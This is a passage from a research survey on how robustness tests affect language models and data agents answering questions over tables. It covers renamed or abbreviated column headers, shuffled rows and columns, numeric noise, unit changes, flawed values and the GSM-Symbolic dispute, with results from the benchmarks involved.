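Researchers have studied synonyms and abbreviations in headers for longer, but those results can't replace the missing evidence on case. For *ROBUT* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), annotators replaced headers in Wikipedia tables, for example "runner-up" with "second place". The accuracy of TAPAS, a model built for tables, fell from 44.7% to 38.5% with synonyms and from 43.4% to 35.1% with abbreviations. GPT-3 lost 1.8 and 2.3 points, or about four or five of the 200 questions in each sample.

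A small net drop in accuracy can hide a larger number of changed answers. With synonyms as headers, GPT-3 failed 9.3% of the questions it had solved with the original headers, a share called the *conditional failure rate*. The net drop is smaller because GPT-3 also solved some questions it had failed before. Zhao and colleagues used a setting that makes GPT-3's answers vary between runs, so some of these changes probably have nothing to do with the headers.

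Luoma and Kumar compared whole databases under different names. They took 9 real databases and 503 questions and sorted the table and column names into three levels: full words, abbreviations that a non-expert can work out, and abbreviations that a non-expert can't. They then made a version of each database at each level. Before running a model's query, they translated its names back to the originals, so the renaming could not break the database itself. Besides checking answers, they measured how many of the necessary tables and columns the model had found. If $G$ is the set of names in the reference query and $P$ the set in the model's query, then

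$$\text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap P|}{|G|}.$$

For the sales question, $G$ contains the table "sales" and the columns "Region" and "Revenue". A query that uses the right table and region column but the wrong revenue column has a recall of 2/3. Recall fell by about 20% at the least readable level in all the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Changing full words to decipherable abbreviations had a smaller effect.

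These levels combine several kinds of change. Going from VegHeight to vegetation_height alters case, naming convention and abbreviation at once. For naming convention alone, Luoma and Kumar offer only the observation that when a column name contained spaces, models tended to rewrite it in snake_case or camelCase instead of putting it in quotation marks. The rewritten name doesn't exist in the database.

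In *EGREFINE*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of abbreviating column names, such as "country" to "cntry", more directly. They ran 2,853 questions through three text-to-SQL systems, all using the open model Qwen3.5-27B. They also tried to reverse the harm from abbreviation by having a model propose clearer names, and kept a name only if it improved results on questions that used the column.

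| System | Original names | Abbreviated names | After selective renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 72.8% | 70.9% | 73.4% |
| DIN-SQL | 80.4% | 76.7% | 79.2% |
| MAC-SQL | 63.8% | 59.6% | 60.2% |

Abbreviations lowered scores by 1.9 to 4.2 points. The recovery is probably overstated for C3 and DIN-SQL, because Wang and colleagues used those two systems and the same questions to choose the names. They checked for this problem on BIRD with 96 new questions and found a gain of 1.04 points, or one question. Without the selection step, DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL scored lower with the model's top-ranked names than with the abbreviations.

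MAC-SQL, which passes each query through several model-driven steps, gained least. When "gf" became "government_form", it dropped the counting step from its query for a question about how many types of government there are in Africa. MAC-SQL went from right to wrong on 7.7% of the questions that used renamed columns, compared with 3.8% for C3 and 2.1% for DIN-SQL. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way MAC-SQL rewrites queries, though run-to-run variation may account for some of the changes.

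In *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design*, Zhang, Miao and Wang (2026) also replaced obscure names with descriptive ones. Renaming alone added 0.5 to 2.6 points across four systems and two benchmarks. With GPT-5.4 mini, the newest model they tried, it added 0.1 points on questions from BIRD and 0.8 on questions from Spider.

They give two examples in which a redesigned database with new names led to a wrong query, but in both the answer key looks more doubtful than the model's query. One question asks about the branch with the second-highest number of crimes in 1995. The query marked wrong sorts by the column crime_count_95, while the one marked correct counts accounts dated 1995. The other question asks for a customer's nationality, and the query marked correct returns the customer's market segment.

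### When a poor name makes the task harder

An agent may do worse on abbreviated column names because they leave out information any reader would need, not because the agent is brittle. Luoma and Kumar define their least readable names as those a non-expert can't understand without documentation, and their basic prompt supplied only names and data types. Failures on these names are therefore weak evidence of brittleness, however common such names are in practice. Abbreviations that a non-expert can work out make a fairer test, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were the models least sensitive to them.

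*KaggleDBQA* (2021) tested whether obscure column names lower accuracy because models can't understand them or because they share few words with the question. It expanded abbreviations by hand, such as t_fed_rev to "total federal revenue". Together with column descriptions, this improved accuracy by 5%. But expansion can't fully separate the two explanations, because it makes the name clearer and also adds words that may appear in the question. Replacing a name with a good synonym separates them better, because it removes the shared word but keeps the meaning.

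Some of the information lost in an abbreviation is available elsewhere in the database. Wang and colleagues kept the abbreviated names and had a model describe each column from its name, its neighbours and 20 of its values. Adding these descriptions to C3's prompt raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 72.5%. No person had supplied the missing meanings, so a system that examined the data could have worked out at least some of them. The descriptions might also have helped with the original names, so the gain doesn't show how much of the accuracy lost to abbreviation they recovered.

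On BIRD, missing knowledge seems to matter more than column names. Hints supplied with the questions raised the three systems' scores by about 13 to 24 points, while selective renaming raised them by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The renaming changed only 28 of 798 columns, but a hint can also contain facts that would not fit in a column name.

A tester can control for lost information by supplying a data dictionary with both versions of the table. The entry would be "Revenue: income from this sale" for the original and "Rev: income from this sale" for the perturbed version. The tester can then check the log to see whether the agent opened the dictionary. If the agent read the entry and still fails more often with "Rev", missing meaning is no longer a good explanation.

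## Row and column order

Shuffling a table takes less judgement than renaming its headers, because every word and number stays the same. The tester mainly has to check that the order carried no information.

### When order is irrelevant

Take a table $T$ with a header row, $n$ data rows and $m$ columns. Let $\sigma$ be any reordering of the data rows and $\tau$ any reordering of the columns. Each header moves with its column, and the header row stays on top. If $A(Q,T)$ is the correct answer to question $Q$, the task is *permutation invariant* when

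$$A(Q,\,T_{\sigma,\tau}) = A(Q,\,T)\quad\text{for every }\sigma\text{ and }\tau.$$

The sales table has 4! × 2! = 48 possible layouts, and total North revenue is 180 in all of them. A table with eight data rows and eight columns has about 1.6 billion layouts, so a test can only sample them.

Invariance depends on the question as well as the table. The earlier question about revenue in the first row obviously lacks it, but other cases are easier to miss:

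- A monthly series with a date column survives a shuffle, though the solver now has to sort it before comparing one month with the next. Without the dates, it has the same problem as the earlier question about the latest North sale.
- Suppose South also had a sale of 120. "Which region had the largest sale?" now has two right answers, and code that returns the first maximum will pick whichever comes first. If the answer key lists only one region, a shuffle can turn a pass into a failure.
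- A running total for the sales table reads 120, 200, 260, 360. If the rows move to the order North 60, South 100, South 80, North 120 and take these values with them, the column reads 260, 360, 200, 120 and is no longer a running total.
- An instruction to keep the first row for each region retains North 120 and South 80 in the original table, but North 60 and South 100 after the same shuffle.

Column order matters less often, but it can. The spreadsheet function VLOOKUP, for example, finds its result by counting columns from the left.

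Shi and colleagues exclude several of these cases from their row shuffle. They reject workbooks whose formulas refer across rows in ways the shuffle can't handle safely, and they leave titles, footnotes and subtotals in place. They also require at least five data rows, so the sales table would be too small. At least 80% of the rows must change position, which mostly affects short tables because a random shuffle leaves one row in place on average, however long the table is. About a quarter of random shuffles of five rows would break this rule.

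### Reading the table and computing with it

A model that reads a table in its prompt receives a single sequence of text. Here are the first lines of the sales table in its original form and with the columns swapped:

```
Region,Revenue      Revenue,Region
North,120           120,North
South,80            80,South
```

Moving a row shifts a block of text without changing anything inside it. Moving a column changes the sequence within every row.

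An agent that computes with code can avoid both problems, but only if the code refers to names and not positions:

```python
sales.loc[sales["Region"] == "North", "Revenue"].sum()
# 180 in any order
sales["Revenue"].iloc[[0, 2]].sum()
# 180 originally, 140 after the row shuffle above
sum(float(r[1]) for r in rows if r[0] == "North")
# 180 originally, 0 if the columns swap places
```

Row order can also affect code that doesn't refer to rows by position, because agents often look at the first few rows before writing any code. For example, a file of 500 sales might have one region entered as "north" instead of "North". If that sale is in the third row, the agent will probably see it and allow for it. If a shuffle moves it to row 300, the agent may write an exact comparison with "North" and report a total that is slightly too low. The test is fair because the shuffle doesn't change the correct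 total.

Unlike a plain shuffle, *FREB-TQA* (2024) can reveal which answer positions cause errors. For questions whose answer is in a single cell, it moves the row with the answer to the top, middle or bottom third of the table, or the column with the answer to the front or back half.

### Average order and worst order

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, measured how row and column order affects models that read tables as text. They used three question sets: WTQ (Wikipedia tables), TATQA (financial reports) and FeTaQA (free-form answers). The tables average 10 to 12 rows and 4 or 5 columns. They removed questions that depend on order, which they found by searching for words such as "first", "last" and "top" and checking the matches by hand. This removed 3.0% of WTQ, none of TATQA and 0.6% of FeTaQA.

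A separate model graded each answer from 0 to 1 for agreement with the reference answer, without seeing the table. The scores are therefore averages of these grades, not shares of correct answers. If $s(\sigma,\tau)$ is the score on one layout, two quantities are of interest:

$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{n!\,m!}\sum_{\sigma,\tau}s(\sigma,\tau),\qquad \text{worst case}=\min_{\sigma,\tau}s(\sigma,\tau).$$

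Shuffling each table once estimates the average effect of reordering. Finding the worst case requires an adversarial search, because there are too many layouts to try them all. Dong and colleagues' search starts with "soft" orders, in which each position holds a weighted mixture of rows or columns. It adjusts the weights to make the correct answer less probable, then rounds the result to the nearest real order. This requires access to the model's internals, so for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 they instead tried orders, kept the most harmful and recombined them.

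| Model and questions | Original | One random order | Worst of 20 random orders | Order found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, WTQ | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TATQA | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o, WTQ | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, TATQA | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

(For Llama on TATQA, the text of *The Power of Order* describes a random-order drop from 0.50 to 0.41, which disagrees with its own results table. The figures above come from the results table. Those in the text match the FeTaQA results, so they are probably a slip.)

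Taking the worst result from 20 orders lowers a score even when order has no effect. A model that answers a question correctly nine times in ten, whatever the layout, will fail at least once in 20 attempts about 88% of the time. The right comparison would be the worst of 20 attempts at the original table.

For Qwen, though, the extra 19 orders matter surprisingly little. If each shuffle made the model miss a different set of questions, the worst-of-20 score should be far below 0.33. It is 0.30, which suggests that almost any shuffle makes Qwen miss much the same questions. So the original order may be special. Wikipedia tables are often sorted by date or rank, which makes them easier to read, and the model may have seen some of these tables in training. Qwen would also miss a question under nearly every shuffle if the answer depended on order and the keyword search had failed to catch it.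 GPT-4o shows a wider gap on WTQ, from 0.78 to 0.65, so the particular order seems to matter more there.

Reordering columns generally lowers scores more than reordering rows. Reversing the rows lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.04 on WTQ and 0.01 on TATQA, while reversing the columns lowered it by 0.13 and 0.18. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because a column change disturbs the text inside every row. Reordering both can lower scores by more than the sum of the two effects. On FeTaQA, the search lowered Qwen's score by 0.02 when it could move only rows, 0.05 when it could move only columns, and 0.19 when it could move both.

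They also examined Llama's attention on one example, a question about which sports competition had the largest average attendance. With the original table, the model correctly named the State of Origin series, with 62,202. With the reordered table, its attention to the cell containing that name fell by more than three quarters, and it copied out much of the table without naming a winner. The copied numbers are garbled, so the model was clearly reading the table badly. But the answer breaks off at "62", the beginning of the right figure, so the model may have run out of space.

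The TATQA results are the hardest to trust as a measure of brittleness. Financial tables often group their rows under headings, and some have a second header row for units or years. Dong and colleagues hold only the top row in place, so a shuffle could separate "Total" from the items it sums or move a row of years into the middle of the data. Their keyword search covered the wording of questions, so it would not catch this.

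### Other models and tables

Xing, He and colleagues (2025) shuffled the tables in *MMTU*, a much broader benchmark that covers 25 kinds of professional table work. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-Chat and DeepSeek-V3, leading models of 2025. Shuffling rows lowered scores, shuffling columns lowered them more, and shuffling both lowered them most. They kept the three left-most columns in place because those usually identify what each row is about, so moving the identifying column can't fully explain the larger drop from column shuffling.

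Xing and colleagues present these results as a chart without exact figures. Some of their tasks depend on position, including one that asks where in a table a given value appears. Unless they updated the answer key after shuffling, a correct response to such a task would count as wrong.

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *The Mighty ToRR*, came to a different conclusion about the average. None of the four table alterations they tested consistently raised or lowered scores, and the average difference was about 0.03. The alterations were reordering rows, reordering columns, exchanging rows and columns, and adding empty rows. The researchers gave 14 models, mostly from 2024, about 100 questions from each of ten datasets. They presented each table in seven text formats, with one unaltered and four altered versions of each format.

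That average hides changes in both directions, as did GPT-3's small net drop with renamed headers. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also measured the gap between a model's best and worst score on each question across all 35 versions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest model, the gap averaged 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure includes the effect of text format, and a range over 35 versions will always look wide. Even so, a net score can badly understate how often layout changes an outcome.

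The two studies' results are hard to reconcile on the questions they share. GPT-4o averaged 0.91 on WTQ across Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' 35 versions, but scored 0.78 after a single random shuffle in *The Power of Order*. The studies used different prompts and scoring rules, and their shuffles also differed because Dong and colleagues reordered rows and columns together. Neither study shows which difference matters. To learn how a shuffle affects a particular agent, a tester should therefore measure it with that agent's own prompt and format.

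### Moving the rows that contain errors

An agent that checks only the first few rows of a file could miss a faulty row further down. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still notice a faulty row when it moves. Their tables contain missing values, implausible values, outliers, inconsistent formats or contradictions. Reviewers had marked the *critical rows*, those with an error that could affect the answer. The models had to list these rows, and an attempt succeeded only if the list included all of them.

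In one experiment, the researchers kept the critical rows of 60 tasks together and moved them in five steps from the front of the table to the back. In another, they spread the critical rows out but kept their average position fixed. They repeated each layout with three different orders of the remaining rows. Three models did the tasks both by reading the table and replying once, and as agents that could also inspect it with Python and reply up to five times. The results table gives the change in success rate in percentage points.

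| Model | Front to back, reading | Front to back, Python | Together to spread out, reading | Together to spread out, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | +11.7 | +7.2 | −16.2 | −2.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | +11.7 | +5.0 | −9.6 | −3.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | +16.7 | +3.3 | −7.9 | −2.1 |

For reading, the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero in all six cases. With Python, every effect is smaller and every interval includes zero, but the agents may still have been affected. The interval for moving Qwen Plus's rows to the back runs from −0.6 to +15.8 points, so that effect could be as large as it was for reading. The evidence for a difference between the two modes is stronger for spacing, where Python reduced the harm by 13.9 points for Qwen Plus and 5.8 for GPT-5 Mini, with both intervals above zero. Part of this reduction may come from the additional replies rather than the code.

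The models found errors more often near the end of the table, whereas an agent that looks only at the first rows would find them more often near the start. But Zhang and colleagues put the whole table in the prompt even when the agent had Python, so their result is weak evidence about an agent that has to open a file and choose how much of it to print.

They also used shuffling as a remedy. Qwen Plus inspected each table five times, either in the same order or in five random orders, and combined the rows it had reported. Shuffling raised the share of tasks in which it found every critical row from 58.9% to 78.7%. However, the sampling setting made its output nearly deterministic, so repeated inspections in the same order had little chance to find anything new. The share of correct final answers rose by 4.2 points, with an interval that just includes zero. With shuffled inspections and detailed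 repair instructions, Qwen Plus found every critical row in 111 tasks but still answered 39 of them incorrectly.

### Do these drops apply to agents with code tools?

Reordering lowers the scores of large models as well as small ones. GPT-4o lost 0.28 on TATQA from one random order, more than either of the small models in the table above, and GPT-5's score fell in *MMTU*. These models are no longer the newest, and one could still object that agents with code tools no longer have this problem.

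The part about reading text is better supported, because *The Power of Order*, *MMTU* and *The Mighty ToRR* all give models the table as text. *The Mighty ToRR* excludes tool use to isolate how well models understand tables, so its results can't show what happens when a model uses a program to do the arithmetic.

In an older experiment, access to code did not by itself make GPT-3.5 robust to row order. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Rethinking Tabular Data Understanding with Large Language Models*, gave the model questions from WTQ with and without a Python shell. Shuffling the rows lowered its accuracy from 59.5% to 52.2% when it reasoned in text, and from 55.9% to 47.9% when it used Python. The prompt contained the whole table in both cases, and the model seems to have relied on reading it there. When the prompt for the Python version showed only the first and last three rows, accuracy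 fell by 4.4 points, although the code could still reach the full table.

Some of the loss from shuffling comes from invalid tests, because a few answers depended on row order, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried sorting the tables before the model answered, then examined 50 wrong answers each from the text and Python methods. Sorting had changed the correct answer in 10% of the text errors and 8% of the Python errors, or roughly 4% of all questions. If a random shuffle changes the correct answer to about as many questions, they could explain up to half of the drop. However, the sample is tiny, and GPT-3.5 made far more coding mistakes than current models do.

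The direct evidence suggests that row order has a small effect on recent agents. Zhang and colleagues found no clear loss with Python, and Shi and colleagues found that shuffling rows had only a weak effect on the agents they tested. None of this evidence covers column order. Zhang and colleagues moved only rows, and Liu and colleagues left columns alone because earlier work had found that shuffling them made little difference. Changing column order does the most damage to models that read text, but its effect on agents that write code remains largely unmeasured.

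## Numeric noise, new numbers and changed units

Capitalising headers and shuffling rows don't change any numbers. Changing a number usually changes the correct answer, so the tester has to decide beforehand whether and how that answer should change. The table applies the four common designs to the question "What is total North revenue?", with revenues in dollars and an original answer of 180.

| Design | Change to the sales table | Correct response |
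|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 120 becomes 120.60 | 180.60, which counts as 180 if the grader allows 1% either way |
| New values | 120 becomes 150 | 210 |
| Another unit | every revenue is in cents, and the header says so | 180 dollars |
| Flawed values | 120 becomes −1 or an empty cell | notice the problem, then repair or report it |

In the first three designs, a method that is sound for the original table still works, though a change of unit may require an extra conversion. When the table contains a flawed value, the same method gives a wrong result, and the agent has to notice the flaw to do better.

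### How much noise an answer can absorb

Suppose noise changes each value $x_i$ to $x_i(1+e_i)$, where no $e_i$ is larger than $\delta$ in either direction. If all the values are positive, their total moves by at most

$$\Big|\sum_i x_i e_i\Big| \le \delta \sum_i x_i.$$

If each value moves by at most 1%, the total and the mean also move by at most 1%. The North total stays within 1.80 of 180. In a long table, the total usually moves by much less than 1%, because independent increases and decreases partly cancel.

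This guarantee holds only for positive values. A profit of 100 and a loss of 98 add up to 2. If noise turns them into 101 and −97.02, the total is 3.98, almost twice as much.

Rankings are more fragile than totals. With 1% noise, 100 and 101 can become 101 and 99.99, which reverses their order. To find out when a comparison is safe, let $a$ be the larger value and $b$ the smaller, and let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be the most that noise can move each one. The worst case lowers $a$ and raises $b$, so the order is certain to survive only if $a - s_a > b + s_b$, or

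$$a - b > s_a + s_b.$$

To guarantee that noise won't reorder two values $a$ and $b$, the gap between them has to exceed their largest combined shift, which is $0.01(a+b)$ for 1% noise. If $a$ is 100, then a $b$ of 101 is too close (a gap of 1 against a shift of 2.01) and 102 narrowly fails (2 against 2.02), but 103 is safe. A question about the top seller needs this margin only between the top seller and each of the others, while a full ranking needs it between every pair of neighbours. In the sales table, North and South both total 180, so any noise can put either region ahead.

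Noise doesn't change a threshold stated in the question, so a value $x$ stays on the same side as long as it is further from the threshold than its own shift, $\delta x$. A value closer than that can cross the threshold and change the answer by far more than the noise. For example, the sales of at least 100 dollars in the table are 120 and 100, which add up to 220. If the 100 becomes 99.50, it is no longer included, and the total falls to about 120.

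Rounding also creates thresholds. When rounding 180 to the nearest ten, 1% noise doesn't change the result, because the value would have to fall below 175 or rise above 185. When rounding to the nearest whole number, the thresholds are 179.5 and 180.5, so the noise has to stay below about 0.28%.

Under exact-match grading, an agent that correctly reports 180.60 fails if the key is still 180. Allowing 1% either way fixes this, but also accepts small mistakes and a 180 repeated from memory. It is usually better to run the reference solution on the noisy file and use its result as the new key, with a tight tolerance. This also shows whether a ranking has changed. The margins are still useful for choosing the amount of noise, or for excluding questions that a tiny change could turn into different ones.

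### New numbers and the dispute over GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test with new values uses arithmetic word problems and no agents. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, into templates with variables for the names and numbers. Each template set a range for every number and conditions on the result, such as that it must be a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 new sets of 100, and tested 25 models.

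| Model | Original 100 questions | Average over 50 new sets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0% | 82.1% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% |

Most models scored lower on the new sets, and changing only the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names. Scores also varied between sets, by around 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were trying to reproduce solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

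Some of the reported scores look like copying errors. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version scored 50% and 33% on the original questions, but the results list the same average (25.6%) and spread for both on the new ones. The two versions of Llama3-8b also have the same average (74.6%), which gives the base model an implausible gain of almost 14 points.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) first objected, in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, to the claim that the variation between sets was surprising. If a model has probability $p$ of answering each of $N$ questions correctly, independently of the others, the number of correct answers has variance $Np(1-p)$. For Phi-3.5-mini, with $p = 0.821$ and $N = 100$, this gives a standard deviation of 3.8 questions, compared with the observed 3.4. Since the models almost always gave their most probable output, the variation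 does show that their success depended on the particular names and numbers. But occasional arithmetic errors would produce this variation just as pattern-matching would.

They also tested whether each model's score changed by more than chance would explain. For 21 of the 25 models, it did not. Three models did significantly worse on the new questions and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. Two of these four results, those for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, depend on the suspicious scores. Pooling seven models from different families gave weak evidence of a general decline.

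Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the score on the original 100 questions as exact, although another 100 questions of the same kind could easily have given a score several points higher or lower. In a later version of their work, they accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions and doubt that extensive statistical testing adds much.

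The new questions may also have been harder. In one original problem, a set of 62 toys has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. The template drew the total from between 100 and 500, so it could never produce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models made mistakes in addition, and estimated from this that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three steps right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That gap of 4.5 points is most of the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template. The estimated gap for Llama3-8b-instruct was 0.8 points.

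Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models on the whole set of questions. Their statistical model gives each template its own baseline difficulty, so it compares each original with its own variants, which the earlier critics could not do from published averages. Performance changed significantly for eight of the 20 models. Gemma-7b was not one of them, which fits the suspicion that its reported collapse was a mistake. If new numbers had no effect, testing 20 models at the 5% level would produce about one false positive.

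They confirmed that the new questions contained larger numbers, and they scored each question by adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n.$$

The original toy question, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, scores 5.1, and a version with 50, 40, 60 and 250 scores 7.5. After Długosz and colleagues allowed for this score, the drop in accuracy was no longer significant in four of the eight models. When the models wrote Python functions to do the calculation instead of working it out in text, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect on accuracy. Two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, showed a drop only with the original prompt, and the researchers found no explanation for it except learnt patterns.

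With only 100 original questions, a real drop may not be statistically significant, so new numbers could still have had an effect. The results also show that testers should keep new values about as large as the old ones. The size of the values matters less for an agent that calculates with code, but a larger range can still create ties or cross thresholds in the question.

Mirzadeh and colleagues saw scores fall most when they added an irrelevant clause containing a number to a problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. Clauses like this lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.1%.

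*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses were not public, so Opus wrote new ones for 945 questions. The models' scores again fell sharply. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the clauses as irrelevant, and on those questions the drop was at most 2 points and indistinguishable from zero. Many of the rejected clauses could reasonably change the answer, such as one about baskets that officials later reclassified as two-pointers.

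The filter may also have favoured the models, since a clause that GPT-5.5 easily recognises as irrelevant is probably easy for other models to ignore. When a second model did the filtering, it kept about three times as many clauses, but any drop was still indistinguishable from zero. So the large drop is poor evidence about current models, and much of it may have come from changes that would fail a task contract.

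Later work with new numbers has also found little effect in some settings. *GeoLaux* (2025), a geometry benchmark, used Gemini 3 Pro to change the values in 159 problems and had people check the results. The tested models' scores did not change significantly, and the models almost never gave the answers to the original problems.

*SleuthBench* (2026) takes public tables and inserts statistical patterns that determine the answer, so an agent that remembers the original data still has to find the new pattern. The program that inserts the patterns can also generate new tasks from a new random seed. But inserting a pattern changes what the agent has to find, so a lower score than on the original table could mean only that the new pattern is harder to detect. To make a matched pair, a tester would keep the question and the calculation fixed and change only the values, as when 150 replaces 120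 in the sales table.

### The same quantity in another unit

Changing a column's unit changes every number in it but not the quantities the numbers represent. If the units differ only by a factor $c$, as dollars and cents do, the change multiplies totals and means by $c$ and variances by $c^2$, and leaves rankings and percentage changes the same.

Temperature scales don't work this way, because they also have different zero points. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius increases the recorded number by 100%, but the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68, increases it by 36%. Changing the unit therefore preserves the answer to "Which day was warmer?" but not to "By what percentage did the reading rise?"

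The question also has to specify the unit for the answer. If the sales table is in cents and the question asks for total North revenue without giving a unit, 18,000 cents is as correct as 180 dollars, and a grader that accepts only 180 will record a false failure. Rounding after conversion can also reintroduce small noise. A distance of 120 miles is 193.1 kilometres to one decimal place, which converts back to 119.99 miles.

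The change is a fair test because a careful agent can read the new unit in the header. An agent that overlooks it may give a wrong answer without raising an error. If asked how many sales were above 100 dollars, it could compare 12,000, 8,000, 6,000 and 10,000 with 100 and answer four, when the correct answer is one. Shi and colleagues include unit conversion among their operators for *TrustDABench*. Converting only some of the rows, without marking which ones, would be a different kind of test because the table itself would be faulty.

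### Values the agent should question

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, tested whether models notice faulty data. They recruited 12 data science experts, who chose and cleaned public tables with at least 500 rows and wrote a question for each task. The result was 53 tasks from 27 tables, on subjects from taxi rides to nurses' pay. The experts then wrote 260 functions, each of which inserts one of five kinds of flaw into the data for one task:

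- missing values, such as an empty cell;
- bad values, such as −1, 9999 or "TEST";
- outliers, such as a resting heart rate of 220 beats per minute;
- inconsistent formatting, such as "22 lbs" in one row and "weight = 22" in another;
- inconsistent logic, such as a journey that ends before it starts.

Each function $g$ takes a clean table $T$ and a question $Q$ and returns two tables. The model receives the flawed one, $T_p$. The other, $T_r$, is the table as it should look after cleaning, and a program $f$ calculates the correct answer from it:

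$$g(T,Q) = (T_p, T_r), \qquad A = f(Q, T_r).$$

A function alters at most 10% of the rows, always so that the model gets a wrong answer or an error if it applies $f$ directly to $T_p$.

The correct answer may differ from the one for the original table. Suppose the revenue for the first North sale is missing. If the table also shows that 12 items were sold at 10 dollars each, the agent can restore the 120 and answer 180. Without those columns, the agent must discard the row under the instructions in *RADAR*, so the expected answer would be 60. A careful analyst would warn that this total leaves out a sale, but exact-match grading gives no credit for the warning.

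Gu and colleagues produced 2,980 test items by varying the size of the tables. Their main comparison used ten-column tables of about 8,000 tokens. The model answered in text in the direct setting, and could also run Python for up to five steps in the code setting. In both settings, the prompt included the whole table, a list of all five kinds of flaw and an instruction to look for them. The results are percentages of correct answers.

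| Model and setting | Clean | Missing | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, direct | 17.0 | 13.2 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 28.3 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4.1, code | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct | 71.7 | 50.9 | 56.6 | 47.9 | 56.6 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, code | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| o4-mini, direct | 83.0 | 49.1 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 73.6 | 32.1 |
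| o4-mini, code | 100.0 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |

With code, o4-mini answered every question correctly on clean tables but only 41.1% on tables with contradictory data. Each score is based on about 50 tasks, so the 41.1% could be off by about 13 points either way, which is far less than the 59-point drop.

Code helped much more with calculation than with finding flaws. It raised o4-mini's score by 17 points on clean tables but by only 2 on tables with missing values, and the score on tables with bad values fell slightly. Some agents applied a standard routine, such as dropping every row with an empty cell, without working out what was wrong. That routine is enough when the right response is to discard the row. With code, o4-mini was correct on 67.6% of tasks of that kind, compared with 44.8% of tasks where it had to work out the right value from other cells. Code also made table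 size matter less. Without code, accuracy fell almost to zero at 16,000 tokens, while agents with code stayed fairly steady.

These drops don't show that an agent relied on something irrelevant. An agent that ignored the inserted flaw and did the original calculation perfectly would fail, though it would pass if the change preserved the answer. The fourth premise of the inference from a drop, that a solver who understood the original task would be unaffected, doesn't hold here because the solver must now also inspect and repair the data. The exception is inconsistent formatting, which doesn't change the quantities. Using code, o4-mini lost about 21 points on inconsistent formatting, which is the closest *RADAR* comes to measuring sensitivity to irrelevant details.

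Small random noise would not work with the grader in *RADAR*, which accepts a decimal answer only within one unit of its last decimal place. One question asks for the average return on a set of films, (gross − budget) / budget, and the answer for one version of the table is 2.753. If noise changed every gross and every budget by up to 1%, the answer could change by about 0.076, which is 76 times the grader's tolerance.

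Some of the failures are unrelated to noticing flaws. On one question about nurses, o4-mini's code produced the correct average, 52,786, but the model then recalculated it in its reasoning and submitted 51,738.

All the models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best agents of late 2026 perform. However, Qwen Plus still had similar trouble in Zhang, Fan and colleagues' 2026 experiments on faulty rows.

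### Failures that nobody notices

*Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* (Chen and Arifuzzaman, 2026) studies failures in which an agent's output looks normal but depends on a false assumption. These are more dangerous than a crash on a bad value, which at least alerts the user. In the paper's example, a file lists the members of a stock index on each date as one string of company codes. An agent that takes only the first code from each string will produce a table of returns for one company and present it as the whole index.

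The benchmark DiscRun-Bench has ten groups of data-preparation tasks in 33 variants. It scores separately whether the data are correct and whether the agent warned about the hazards. Some variants name a hazard, while others give only the task, so the agent has to discover the hazards itself. A program compares the data with known values and searches the agent's written answer for keywords that indicate a warning.

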